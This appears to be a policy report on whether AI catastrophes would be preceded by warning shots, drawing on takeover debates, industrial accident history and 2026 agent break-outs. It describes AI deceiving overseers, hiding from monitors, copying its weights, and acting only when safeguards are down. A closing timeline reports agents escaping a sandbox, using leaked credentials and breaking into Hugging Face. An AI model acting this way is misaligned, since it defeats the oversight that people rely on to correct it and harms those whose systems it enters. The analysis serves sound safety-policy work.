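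Kokotajlo argued in the *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* discussion that warnings might not appear even if AI improved gradually. He separated three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. If a system becomes good at deception and judgement before it becomes capable of a takeover, it won't attempt one until it is likely to succeed. He compared this to a ship's crew who plan a mutiny and keep quiet until they have enough support. The captain may get no warning even though the crew's strength and disloyalty grew slowly.

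Shah accepted that people might never see an AI system try to take over the world and fail. He didn't think this mattered much, because he expected deception on a smaller scale. For example, a system might trick a chief executive into giving it all the company's money and then spend it on something else.

Kokotajlo replied that the executive would try to recover the money and shut the system down, so a system with long-term plans would have reason to hold back. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system that needed only a few hours to get what it was after, or one that could use the money to run a copy of itself in a country where the executive couldn't reach it.

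Whether a lesser incident comes first depends a lot on the goals that training happens to produce. A system whose only goal is to finish today's task gains nothing by waiting, so it is likely to misbehave early. A system with long-term goals is more dangerous and has more reason to wait. Early warnings may therefore come mostly from less dangerous systems.

### Whether similar systems would fail together

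People's best hope of learning that AI systems are planning a revolt may be a system that disagrees with the others and reveals the plan. Hubinger argued that there may be no such system, because AI systems may all be misaligned in much the same way. He called this *homogeneity*.

His reasons were mostly economic. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing model. Those that train their own will probably imitate a method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use current models to help build the next ones, which could pass on the same flaws. If developers miss the deception during training, the deployed systems could coordinate and act all at once, leaving people no chance to recover.

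The chance of a warning shot can depend heavily on whether misaligned systems decide independently. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 such systems each have a 10% chance of misjudging their strength and revealing themselves by acting too early. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If they are all copies that make the same decision, the chance is 10%.

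Shah expected developers to use similar algorithms but to *fine-tune* their models differently, training them further for particular jobs. He thought this extra training would affect each model's alignment. He also pointed out that even identical systems could come into conflict if each put its own interests first. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly selects its task and leaves its underlying goals unchanged.

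Several companies now train frontier models, with different data and different safety training, so one company's model could expose a danger that others share. But each company runs a huge number of copies of the same model. The fifty cities with the same water agent have fifty chances to discover its decimal fault, because the agent doesn't try to hide it. If the agent were waiting for an opportunity, fifty copies might give no more warning than one.

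### Whether a survivable disaster would teach the right lesson

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that people might misread even a large disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people, would not act so clumsily that people had time to shut it down. They conclude that a disaster people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI.

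They give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might conclude that the danger was bad people using AI, and that they should hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent model would have recognised the trick. Either lesson would speed up work on superintelligence.

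Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the danger will grow in visible steps. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. A system may not clearly show any alarming behaviour while it is still too weak to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about superintelligence is nearly true by definition, because they mean a system that people could no longer stop. It leaves open whether weaker systems will fail first for the same reasons. They themselves list weaker systems that cheated on coding problems, pretended to be aligned or tried to escape from laboratory servers. These examples support Shah's expectation that minor warnings will come, although Yudkowsky and Soares think people have mostly dismissed them.

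AI incidents may be harder to learn from than engineering accidents because their causes are harder to diagnose. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, so they could change the design. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. If nobody knows why a model deceived its users, it is unclear whether a worse deception would have the same cause.

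### Why warnings may grow rarer

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith expects some warnings but thinks it would be a mistake to rely on them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) covers systems that make plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring such power. Such a system might seek power that nobody meant it to have, because power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith put the risk of an existential catastrophe from this kind of AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and raised his estimate to above 10% a year later.

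Carlsmith uses "warning shot" to mean a case where people notice and correct power-seeking in a comparatively weak system that has some strategic understanding. Nobody has to be hurt, and researchers may provoke the behaviour in a closed environment. Examples include lying to people, breaking out of a test environment, getting into computers without permission, and interfering with the reward signal used in training. He doesn't count false information from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. The warnings that matter most come from systems that can tell a test from real use, because only those systems could behave well in the test while planning to misbehave later.

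Weak AI systems are likely to provide warning shots because people can correct them more easily and because they are worse at predicting when people will catch them. Carlsmith would rather the warnings came early, when the systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to understand the problem. If AI advances very quickly, a dangerous system may follow soon after the first warning. Even then, a short lead time can be useful, since a company can recall a product quickly.

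A warning can also lead to a poor fix. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever it catches the model lying. The developer will then see fewer lies, but the model may have learned either not to lie or to tell only lies the developer won't detect. The training could even help the model work out which lies those are.

As models become more capable, they will get better at recognising when people are watching, so Carlsmith expects warnings to become rarer whether or not the models are better aligned. In an invented example, three models each have 100 chances to break a rule, and the developer monitors 50 of each model's chances. All three break the rule whenever they don't recognise that someone is watching.

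| Invented figures | Monitored chances the model recognises | Times the developer catches it | Times it breaks the rule unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second model | 40 of 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Third model | 50 of 50 | 0 | 50 |

The models are equally willing to break the rule, and each breaks it 50 times without the developer knowing. But the developer sees violations fall from 50 to zero and may conclude that its safety training worked. It might also decide that the first model misbehaved because it wasn't very intelligent.

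Even if AI improves gradually, there may be only a short period in which systems seek power openly, or none at all. The understanding that makes power seem useful to a system is closely related to the understanding that helps it avoid getting caught, so a system could gain both at almost the same time.

Carlsmith doesn't think a catastrophe is inevitable once deployed systems start seeking power. He finds it plausible that failures will become gradually more severe, with systems stealing money, seizing control of infrastructure or manipulating large numbers of people, and that people will contain each failure. Frightening failures might lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. But this process takes time and depends on people seeing the failures. A deployed system might behave well for years, then turn against people after other systems had disrupted society enough to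 improve its chances.

Escalating failures might not cross a high reporting threshold either. The argument Carlsmith examines includes a stage at which power-seeking systems together cause more than $1 trillion in damage. That is a thousand times the figure in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, but it is a total for all the systems. Two thousand separate failures that each caused $500 million in damage and injured nobody would add up to $1 trillion without any of them crossing California's threshold.

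### Different meanings of a warning shot

Some of the dispute is about what counts as a warning shot. In the *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* discussion, Kokotajlo realised that he had been using a higher standard than Shah. By his standard, a warning shot had to kill somebody or cost millions of dollars, since he wanted to know what would persuade people who ignored other evidence. Shah was thinking about what could produce a consensus among experts, and thought a problem that researchers caught during training might be enough.

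Kokotajlo later distinguished "strong" warning shots, such as a failed attempt to take over the world, from "weak" ones. Hubinger proposed a definition between the two, which requires a deployed model to cause obvious harm in the real world. The table shows what each standard implies and whether California's SB 53 would require a report.

| What counts as a warning shot | Who expects one | Would a developer have to report it in California? |
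|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a deceptive model before release | Shah and Kokotajlo expect plenty of evidence of this kind, and Hubinger's argument doesn't rule it out | Not if they found it through a test designed to elicit deception |
| A deployed model causes obvious harm by deceiving people | Shah does; Hubinger doesn't by default; Kokotajlo finds either outcome plausible | Only if loss of control injures someone, the harm is catastrophic, or the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
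| A model tries to take over the world and fails | None of them does | Almost certainly |

Shah gave rough probabilities for warnings of different severity. He gave 95% to minor deceptions that do some damage, mostly to a company's reputation, and 90% to conduct comparable to a crime, such as an AI embezzling money from the company it runs. He gave 60% to major harm that would be huge news, such as an AI blowing up a building and hiding its plan from its own designers. He gave 20% to a failed attempt to take over the world, mainly because he didn't feel he could rule it out.

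These numbers are one researcher's guesses, so their order is more informative than their exact size. The researcher assumed that AI improves without sudden jumps and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems capable of each kind of harm are doing a significant amount of work.

Once the definitions are clear, Shah and Kokotajlo agree on a good deal. Both expect laboratory evidence, and neither is counting on a failed takeover. They still disagree about whether minor warnings would make companies and governments much more careful. Shah and Hubinger still disagree about whether a deceptive model would cause serious but recoverable harm after deployment. This second disagreement matters most if the reporting threshold is high, because a high threshold excludes most laboratory findings and a failed takeover might never happen.

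### Fixing the test in advance

Some critics think the term "warning shot" is circular. Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or it would be a disaster, so one person can see a warning where another sees a minor bug that engineers have already fixed. Someone who promises to take a danger seriously after a warning shot may only be promising to take it seriously once something convinces them.

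This report's definition avoids part of the problem because an event can count as a warning shot even if it convinces no one. But someone must still judge whether the failure shows a larger danger of the same kind, and after the event the developer will have a reason to say that it doesn't.

People could reduce this problem by agreeing on a test before anything happens. For example, a developer and a regulator might agree that the following would count as a warning of loss of control:

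- During ordinary work, a model copies its own weights to a computer outside the developer's network.
- Nobody told it to do this or gave it a task that required it.
- It changes or deletes the logs that would have shown the copying.
- Two outside evaluators confirm these facts, and engineers can still find and delete the copy.

Each condition counters an excuse someone might make later. If the model was doing ordinary work, the developer can't blame an artificial test. The lack of an instruction makes it harder to say that the model was playing a role, and the altered logs make an accident less likely. The last condition keeps a sceptic from demanding proof that would come too late, such as a model taking permanent control of a data centre.

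The developer and regulator should also write down how much the event would change their minds. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's models are dangerously misaligned. She expects the test event to occur within a year with a probability of 60% if they are and 5% if they aren't. If the event occurs, her estimate should rise to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

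If the year passes without the event, her estimate should fall to about 10%. Agreeing to these figures in advance would make it hard for a company to dismiss the event as a bug and for the official to ignore its absence.

But a quiet year is much weaker evidence of safety if the models can tell when people are watching. If a misaligned model would trigger the event only 10% of the time, because it usually hides what it does, a quiet year should lower the official's estimate only from 20% to about 19%. This example illustrates Carlsmith's point. As models become more capable, officials can infer less from the absence of a warning, even though a warning may still be strong evidence.

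A test written in advance can also miss a danger that nobody imagined. Developers might train their models to avoid the listed behaviour without removing its cause. These are good reasons to use several tests and revise them. But revisions should apply only to later events, so that people can't change a test whenever they dislike the result.

### Lesser versions of four catastrophes

The likelihood of a warning also depends on the kind of catastrophe. The examples in the table are invented, and the last column shows how California's law would apply to them.

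| Catastrophe | What a lesser version might look like | Would a developer have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| An attack with a biological weapon made with AI's help | Police arrest someone whose pathogen didn't work | No, because nobody was hurt |
| An AI-driven cyberattack on essential services | A model shuts down one hospital's computers and causes $20 million in damage | Not for the damage alone; an injury would count if it resulted from loss of control |
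| Permanent loss of control of an AI system | A model runs a copy of itself on rented computers and does no damage | Only if it deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Slow erosion of society's resilience or of human influence | Residents trust the water company's alarms slightly less each year | No, because there is no incident to report |

Smaller attacks may give little warning of a biological catastrophe. A badly made contagious pathogen may infect nobody, while one that works may spread from ten people to thousands, whether or not the terrorist intended it. The lesser events are therefore likely to be failed attempts rather than successful attacks with a few victims. In 1993, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but they used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody is known to have fallen ill.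 Less than two years later, the cult released the nerve gas sarin in the city's subway, killing more than a dozen people.

A law that requires reports only after serious injuries would not cover a failed attempt like the anthrax attack. It might cover an attack with a poison that doesn't spread, because the number of victims would depend more directly on how much poison the attacker made. Such an attack would also be a fair warning about later AI-assisted attacks, even if people learned little from it about superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

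Cyberattacks are much more likely to give a warning. Attackers can start with one company and move on to others, and the victims often notice because their systems stop working. But most of these attacks would cause far less than $1 billion in damage, so they would fall below a high reporting threshold. Attackers may instead spend months hiding malicious software in many organisations' computers and then activate it all on the same day. In that case, the lesser incident would be a near miss, in which someone discovers the software before it does any harm.

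The argument about waiting matters most for loss of control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines this as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) classifies such events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

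An event can be severe without being persistent, or the reverse. If an agent wipes a hospital's records but engineers stop it within an hour, the event is severe but brief. If a model copies itself to computers that nobody can identify and does nothing harmful for the moment, the event has no victims yet, but it is a much better warning of permanent loss of control because nobody can switch the model off. A reporting threshold based on injuries measures severity and largely ignores persistence.

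### Indicators of loss of control

Officials could also watch for behaviour that tends to come before a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method called Indications and Warning. An *indicator* is a behaviour that would be worrying if observed, and an *indication* is documented evidence that it has occurred.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, as summarised by its publisher, lists indicators such as models getting around shutdown mechanisms, changing their behaviour to evade evaluation, or hiding their reasoning from the tools researchers use to study it. These can all occur without anyone being injured, and so can the less dramatic indicators, such as a model that gradually becomes less aligned over repeated deployments or one that completes code well but keeps failing to make it secure.

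The framework has five warning levels. At Level 0, nobody has observed any indicator. At Level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Ritika Verma said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) about the report that a Level 3 situation is serious but still reversible. At Level 4, people may be losing the ability to reverse it, as the system hides its actions or works against safety mechanisms.

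Verma said that real harm might already have occurred by Level 4. If a reporting duty begins with injury, officials might receive the first mandatory report when people are already losing the ability to intervene. An authority that used the five levels could ask for reports at Level 2, when there is more time. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the institute placed a group of this year's incidents at Level 2.

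However, the levels depend on what people observe, so a system that hides its dangerous tendencies perfectly would be at Level 0, just like a system that has none. Mariami Tkeshelashvili says in the *Q&A* that loss of control happens incrementally, as a model first withholds information, then misleads people, and later acts against their intentions. If she is right, the levels could provide a series of warnings. But if a capable model waits to act until it can succeed, the situation could go straight from Level 0 to Level 4.

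Independent checks would help because they don't require a model to make a mistake in public. Researchers can look for signs of deception inside the model, test whether it behaves differently when it has no indication that it is being watched, and use separate systems to monitor it. These methods may also fail if the model can detect the checks or the tools give a false picture of its reasoning.

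### Erosion without an event

Slow erosion differs from the other catastrophes because its lesser version is an earlier stage of the same process. If residents ignore one water alarm in ten this year and two in ten next year, no particular day separates the warning from the danger.

People could have years of evidence of this kind of catastrophe without ever filing a report, because a reporting threshold, whether high or low, applies only to events.

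## What other industries show about precursors

Smaller AI failures that precede a catastrophe are useful as warnings only if they are related to it. For example, a water company whose billing software misreads meters could correct every bill and learn nothing about a decimal error in the AI agent that controls its chemical dosing. Factories, refineries and nuclear plants have kept accident records for much longer than AI companies, and safety engineers have argued since 1931 about whether the minor events in those records predict the serious ones.

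### Heinrich's ratio

In 1931, H. W. Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Trainers usually draw these numbers as a pyramid with the major injury at the top. Heinrich thought the minor injuries held the most valuable clues to the causes of accidents. Many safety managers went further and assumed that halving the small accidents would halve the grave ones too.

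In a 2012 poll that Loud (2016) cites, 86% of safety professionals thought Heinrich's theories were at least somewhat valid. Some engineers use Heinrich's ratio to estimate how many accidents went unrecorded. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* counts one sand-casting explosion in China since 2001 and infers from the ratio that 29 minor-injury accidents and 300 harmless ones also happened.

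The evidence for the ratio is poor. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, tried and failed to find the original research. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of Heinrich's book, told him that he had only the earlier editions to work from. If the ratio did hold for AI, it would be a strong argument for reporting near misses, because developers would have about 300 chances to find the cause of each disaster beforehand.

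Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents from edition to edition. In the first edition they all had the same cause. In the second they were "of the same kind", and in the third they also involved the same person. He never explained these changes or mentioned new data. In the fourth edition, 28 years after the first, he wrote for the first time that he had studied more than 5,000 cases. To fit the ratio, more than 4,500 of them would have to be accidents that injured nobody, and companies rarely kept files on those. Manuele doubts that the database existed.

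The same-person condition leads to absurd results. Manuele imagines a construction worker who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. The ratio implies that he has a ten in eleven chance of being uninjured.

Many people also misunderstand the top of the pyramid. Heinrich counted any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation official as a major injury, and he wrote that most of these were not deaths, fractures or amputations. Manuele describes a safety director whose company in one year had one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work. The director thought this confirmed Heinrich's ratio, but by Heinrich's definition all 31 were major injuries.

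Later researchers found pyramids of very different shapes. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) lists a 1969 study with 600 harmless incidents for each major injury and a 1972 study with 175. In British data, construction had 3,569 harmless events for each injury that employers had to report, while food manufacturing had 48. These pyramids have little in common except that small accidents outnumber large ones.

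Rebbitt still thinks a company can learn from its own ratio. Suppose a factory usually receives 20 near-miss reports for every injury, and one year it receives five. Its workers may be reporting fewer of their near misses, or the work may have become more dangerous. Either would be worth knowing, even though other factories can't use 20 as a benchmark.

### Minor injuries and deaths

Small accidents and fatal ones do not always become rarer together, as they should if they had the same causes. Manuele cites American workers' compensation data in which claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much between 1999 and 2003 as claims below $2,000. Researchers who compared American states found that those with fewer construction injuries tended to have more construction deaths. Rebbitt notes that poor reporting may explain part of this, because an employer can hide a sprained wrist much more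 easily than a death.

Differences in cause probably explain some of it too. In *Factors Associated with Fatal Occupational Accidents among Mexican Workers*, transport played a part in 40.3% of deaths but only 4.6% of injuries that left no disability. A company could prevent many cut fingers without making its lorries safer. But the causes do overlap, since the most common unsafe act in both deaths and lesser injuries was failing to secure equipment or take precautions.

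Mining provides better evidence for Heinrich. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) used American mine-safety records and found that less severe incidents at a mine could predict deaths the following year, though with significant caveats. This is plausible because a rock that falls from a mine roof can miss a miner, bruise him or kill him, depending on where he is standing. But this doesn't prove that preventing minor injuries would prevent deaths, because a badly run mine may have many of both for separate reasons.

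Manuele accepts an exception that fits the mining example. He writes that frequent accidents may reveal a danger of death if they involve a high-energy source such as electricity or moving vehicles. For example, a faulty cable that gives one worker a mild shock could kill another who touches it with wet hands.

### The refinery with a low injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid spilled from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. Many of the people who died had come straight from a lunch celebrating their safety record. Loud reports that the refinery's injury rate had just reached a record low, a third of the industry's rate.

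BP asked an independent panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, to find out what had gone wrong with its safety management. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from *process safety*, or keeping dangerous materials inside tanks and pipes. As Izundu reported, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign of good process safety. Most personal injuries at a refinery come from accidents such as slips and falls, which have little to do with whether a gauge on a tower works.

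The refinery had precursors that its injury rate didn't reveal. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the same vent stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. Neither BP nor the previous owner had investigated. The panel found that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five of its American refineries, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* urged BP to adopt new safety indicators and a better system for reporting incidents.

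Loud gives two similar examples. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work before an explosion killed 11 people in 2010. DuPont won a national safety award in 2013, and the following year four of its employees died in a chemical release in Texas. These cases show that a workplace with a low injury rate can still be very dangerous, but they don't show that a low rate is itself a bad sign. Loud chose companies that had disasters, and many plants with low injury rates never have one.

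An AI developer could make BP's mistake by treating a fall in user complaints as evidence that its agents will stay inside their test environments, when complaints might have fallen because the agents had become more polite.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

A stuck valve at a nuclear plant in Ohio is a much better example of a precursor. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant was running at 9% power when a faulty signal cut off the water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to release it. After opening and closing nine times, the valve stuck open and cooling water began to escape.

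As the pressure fell, some of the water boiled, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the tank where the operators measured the level. This misled them, because the gauge showed a full tank while the reactor was losing water. About 25 minutes later an operator realised what had happened and closed a backup valve, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*. Engineers later found that the relief valve's control circuit was missing a relay.

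Eighteen months later the same sequence led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors.

| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 9% | 97% |
| First failure | One steam generator lost its water supply | Both steam generators lost their main supply, and closed valves blocked the backup |
| Relief valve | Opened and stuck | Opened and stuck |
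| Level gauge | Read high while the reactor lost water | Read high while the reactor lost water |
| Emergency pumps | Operators cut back the flow | Operators cut back the flow |
| Time until someone stopped the leak | About 25 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Result | An estimated two weeks of repairs | A partial meltdown |

The editor who introduced Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* wrote that the events at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island started almost identically. Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse on the night of its event. At Three Mile Island, more than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. Davis-Besse was running at lower power, so it had much less heat to remove, and an operator there noticed the leak much sooner.

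The 1977 event injured nobody and released no radioactivity, according to the NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1977), so a duty to report only injuries would not have covered it. But nuclear plants had to report more than injuries, and the plant's superintendent phoned the NRC the next morning. Another NRC record documents a stuck relief valve at Three Mile Island itself on 29 March 1978, a year before the accident.

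The first three of the four conditions for preventing a catastrophe were therefore met: a lesser event had occurred, the plant had reported it, and there was plenty of time. The fourth, the response, failed. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes how Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, suggested in November 1977 that the company tell its customers about Davis-Besse. A colleague replied that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well.

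*Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) classifies Three Mile Island as a near miss that caused no deaths or injuries and cost $973 million. An AI accident with the same toll would fall just below the $1 billion figure in California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

### Scoring an event by what could have followed

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979 to look for such events systematically. Its analysts estimate the *conditional probability of core damage*, which is the chance that an event would have damaged the reactor's fuel, given what had already failed. They treat those failures as certain and use normal failure rates for the remaining safeguards.

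Suppose, with invented figures, that a relief valve has stuck open. The operators can close a backup valve, but fail to do so in time in one case out of ten. Emergency pumps can replace the lost water, but fail in one case out of 20. If the two failures are independent,

P(core damage | stuck valve) = 1/10 × 1/20 = 0.005

On average, one stuck valve in 200 would then lead to core damage. But at Three Mile Island the failures weren't independent. The operators missed the leak and cut back the pumps because of the same misleading gauge. If operators who miss the leak cut back the pumps half the time, the probability of core damage is 1/10 × 1/2, or 0.05, ten times as high.

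The program counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. It also scores dangerous conditions. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The lining held, and nobody was injured. The NRC's analysts estimated that the condition had added about 0.006 to the probability of core damage, six times the level for a significant precursor.

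Time is another useful measure. In June 1985 an operator's error and equipment failures disabled both backup pumps at Davis-Besse, and the steam generators boiled dry in about 15 minutes. Without the operators' repairs, the water level might have fallen below the top of the reactor core within 37 minutes, according to an NRC estimate cited by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2005). A regulator could use such an estimate to judge how little time another crew would have to respond to a similar failure.

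Scores like these let a regulator compare a corroded lid with a stuck valve, even if neither has hurt anyone. But analysts can score only the sequences they have thought of, and they need failure rates for each step. According to the NRC record, the main reference study of failure rates did not include the control system that sent the faulty signal in 1977. A score can look precise even when the analysts have left out the most dangerous sequence.

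### How many smaller events to expect

A regulator who knew nothing about causes could still compare the sizes of events. The sizes of earthquakes and terrorist attacks roughly follow a *power law*, in which large events are rarer than small ones by a fixed rule. For events that kill at least one person, the simplest version is

P(at least x deaths) = 1 / x^α

The exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, one event in 50 kills at least 50 people, so an average of 49 smaller events come before the first one that large. If α is 0.7, roughly one event in 15 or 16 is that large (50^0.7 is about 15.5), so an average of only about 14 smaller events come first.

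These are averages, and the actual number may be much lower. With an exponent of 0.7, there is a 6% chance that the first deadly event kills at least 50 people, and a 28% chance that fewer than five smaller deadly events come before the first one that large.

The same rule shows how many warnings a reporting threshold would provide. If developers report only events with at least r deaths, the expected number of reports before the first event with at least c deaths is

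(c / r)^α − 1

| Developers report events with at least | First event with at least | Earlier reports if α = 1 | Earlier reports if α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 50 deaths | 49 | About 14 |
| 10 deaths | 50 deaths | 4 | About 2 |
| 50 deaths | 5,000 deaths | 99 | About 24 |

The last row supports the case for a high threshold. A power law has the same shape at every scale, so an authority concerned mainly with events that kill thousands could expect plenty of warnings even if developers reported only events that killed at least 50 people, but each warning would come only after those deaths.

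### When the largest events don't fit

The power law is least reliable for the largest events, which matter most here. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette studied the sizes of nuclear accidents in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017). After Three Mile Island the typical accident became cheaper, but the costs followed a power law with an exponent of only about 0.5 to 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events in the data.

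They also found that the most extreme accidents were larger than a power law fitted to the rest would predict. They call such outliers "dragon kings" and suggest that a different process takes over once an accident runs out of control. For example, a leak might stay small while the containment building holds but become enormous if the building breaks. The evidence comes from very few accidents, but it is a good reason not to estimate the worst case from ordinary accidents.

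Some systems may have no small losses before a large one. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes a mathematical model in which an AI system does no damage until some quantity crosses a critical value, after which the damage can be huge. An authority that waited for minor harm would get no warning, so it would have to monitor that quantity instead. Perrier suggests that the quantity might be the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system, but leaves the question open. The model uses no accident data, so it shows only that such a pattern is possible.

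Counting small accidents also fails to show how likely a large one is when the large one has a different cause. Suppose AI agents cause ten small accidents a year through arithmetic errors, none of which could kill more than a few people. Suppose also that each year there is a one-in-30 chance that a model escapes its developer's control and causes a catastrophe. On average, about 300 small accidents would come before the catastrophe, matching the number of harmless accidents in Heinrich's ratio. If developers then eliminated nine-tenths of the arithmetic errors, only about 30 small accidents would come before the catastrophe, but it would be just as likely.

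### How far this applies to AI

An event is an informative precursor because it shares a mechanism with the disaster, not because it is less severe. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse hurt no one, but it showed how a reactor could melt down. Nobody could have learned how a disaster might happen from a sprained ankle at Texas City, even though it was an actual injury.

The water agent's cancelled overdose can be scored the same way as a stuck valve. Suppose the engineer on duty would miss such an order one time in five, and an alarm on the outgoing water would fail one time in ten. The order would then have had a 1/5 × 1/10, or 2%, chance of poisoning the city. If each of the fifty cities that run the agent receives one such order, the chance of at least one poisoning is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. By contrast, if the residents' itchy skin came from a worn valve that can let through only a little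 caustic soda, that incident would score close to zero, even though it hurt a few hundred people.

The lesson from nuclear power applies more strongly to AI in one respect. Two reactors from the same supplier still have different crews, valves and repair records, but fifty copies of a model are identical, so a fault in one is in all of them. Whether the fault causes harm also depends on what each city connects to its agent.

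AI models change much faster than reactors. Engineers can estimate how often a relief valve sticks because plants use similar valves for decades. A developer might release several new models in the 18 months between the Davis-Besse incident and the Three Mile Island accident, and further training can remove one fault and introduce another. The failure rate of last year's model may therefore be a poor guide to this year's. An old near miss is still relevant if the new model has the same fault or depends on the same safeguards, so developers would need to test for both.

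An AI analyst would also find it harder to define the outcome whose probability they should calculate. Core damage is well defined, and engineers can trace it back to failures in pumps and valves. Wei and Heim point out that AI can cause harms that traditional safety science didn't anticipate, including psychological manipulation and violations of civil liberties. An analyst could still map a useful sequence of failures leading to the poisoning of a city, but there may be no such sequence for a gradual loss of trust.

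The comparison is weakest for a model that acts strategically. A valve sticks whether or not the emergency pumps are working, so analysts can multiply failure rates if they account for shared causes. A model that was trying to escape might wait until two safeguards were out of service at once. If one is down 10% of the time and the other 5%, and they fail independently, both are down only 0.5% of the time. But a model that could recognise those moments and acted only then would face neither safeguard, and it would leave no failed attempts for anyone to score.

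Precursor scoring is therefore better suited to errors like the misplaced decimal point than to a model that hides its intentions. Even for errors, an authority would need to know which safeguards failed, which one stopped the event, and where else the same model relies on them, in addition to having a description of the harm.

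## How the agent break-outs of 2026 fared against the thresholds

The superintendent at Davis-Besse phoned the nuclear regulator the morning after the relief valve stuck. When a team at OpenAI saw in late May 2026 that the company's AI agents were getting onto the internet when they should have been cut off from it, no law clearly required anyone to tell a regulator. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. That break-in and the similar cases that came to light in the following months were the first real test of the reporting laws.

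### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

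OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that traced the problem back to May. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) covers the victim's side.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training, though they were supposed to work alone; by 26 May, some had reached the internet without permission and others had used strangers' leaked Hugging Face credentials | An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incidents did not know how much it mattered |
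| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run | A security tool raised an alarm; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Crashed an internal software service after taking administrator's control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, closed some gaps, told the service's maker and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI began investigating only on 19 July |
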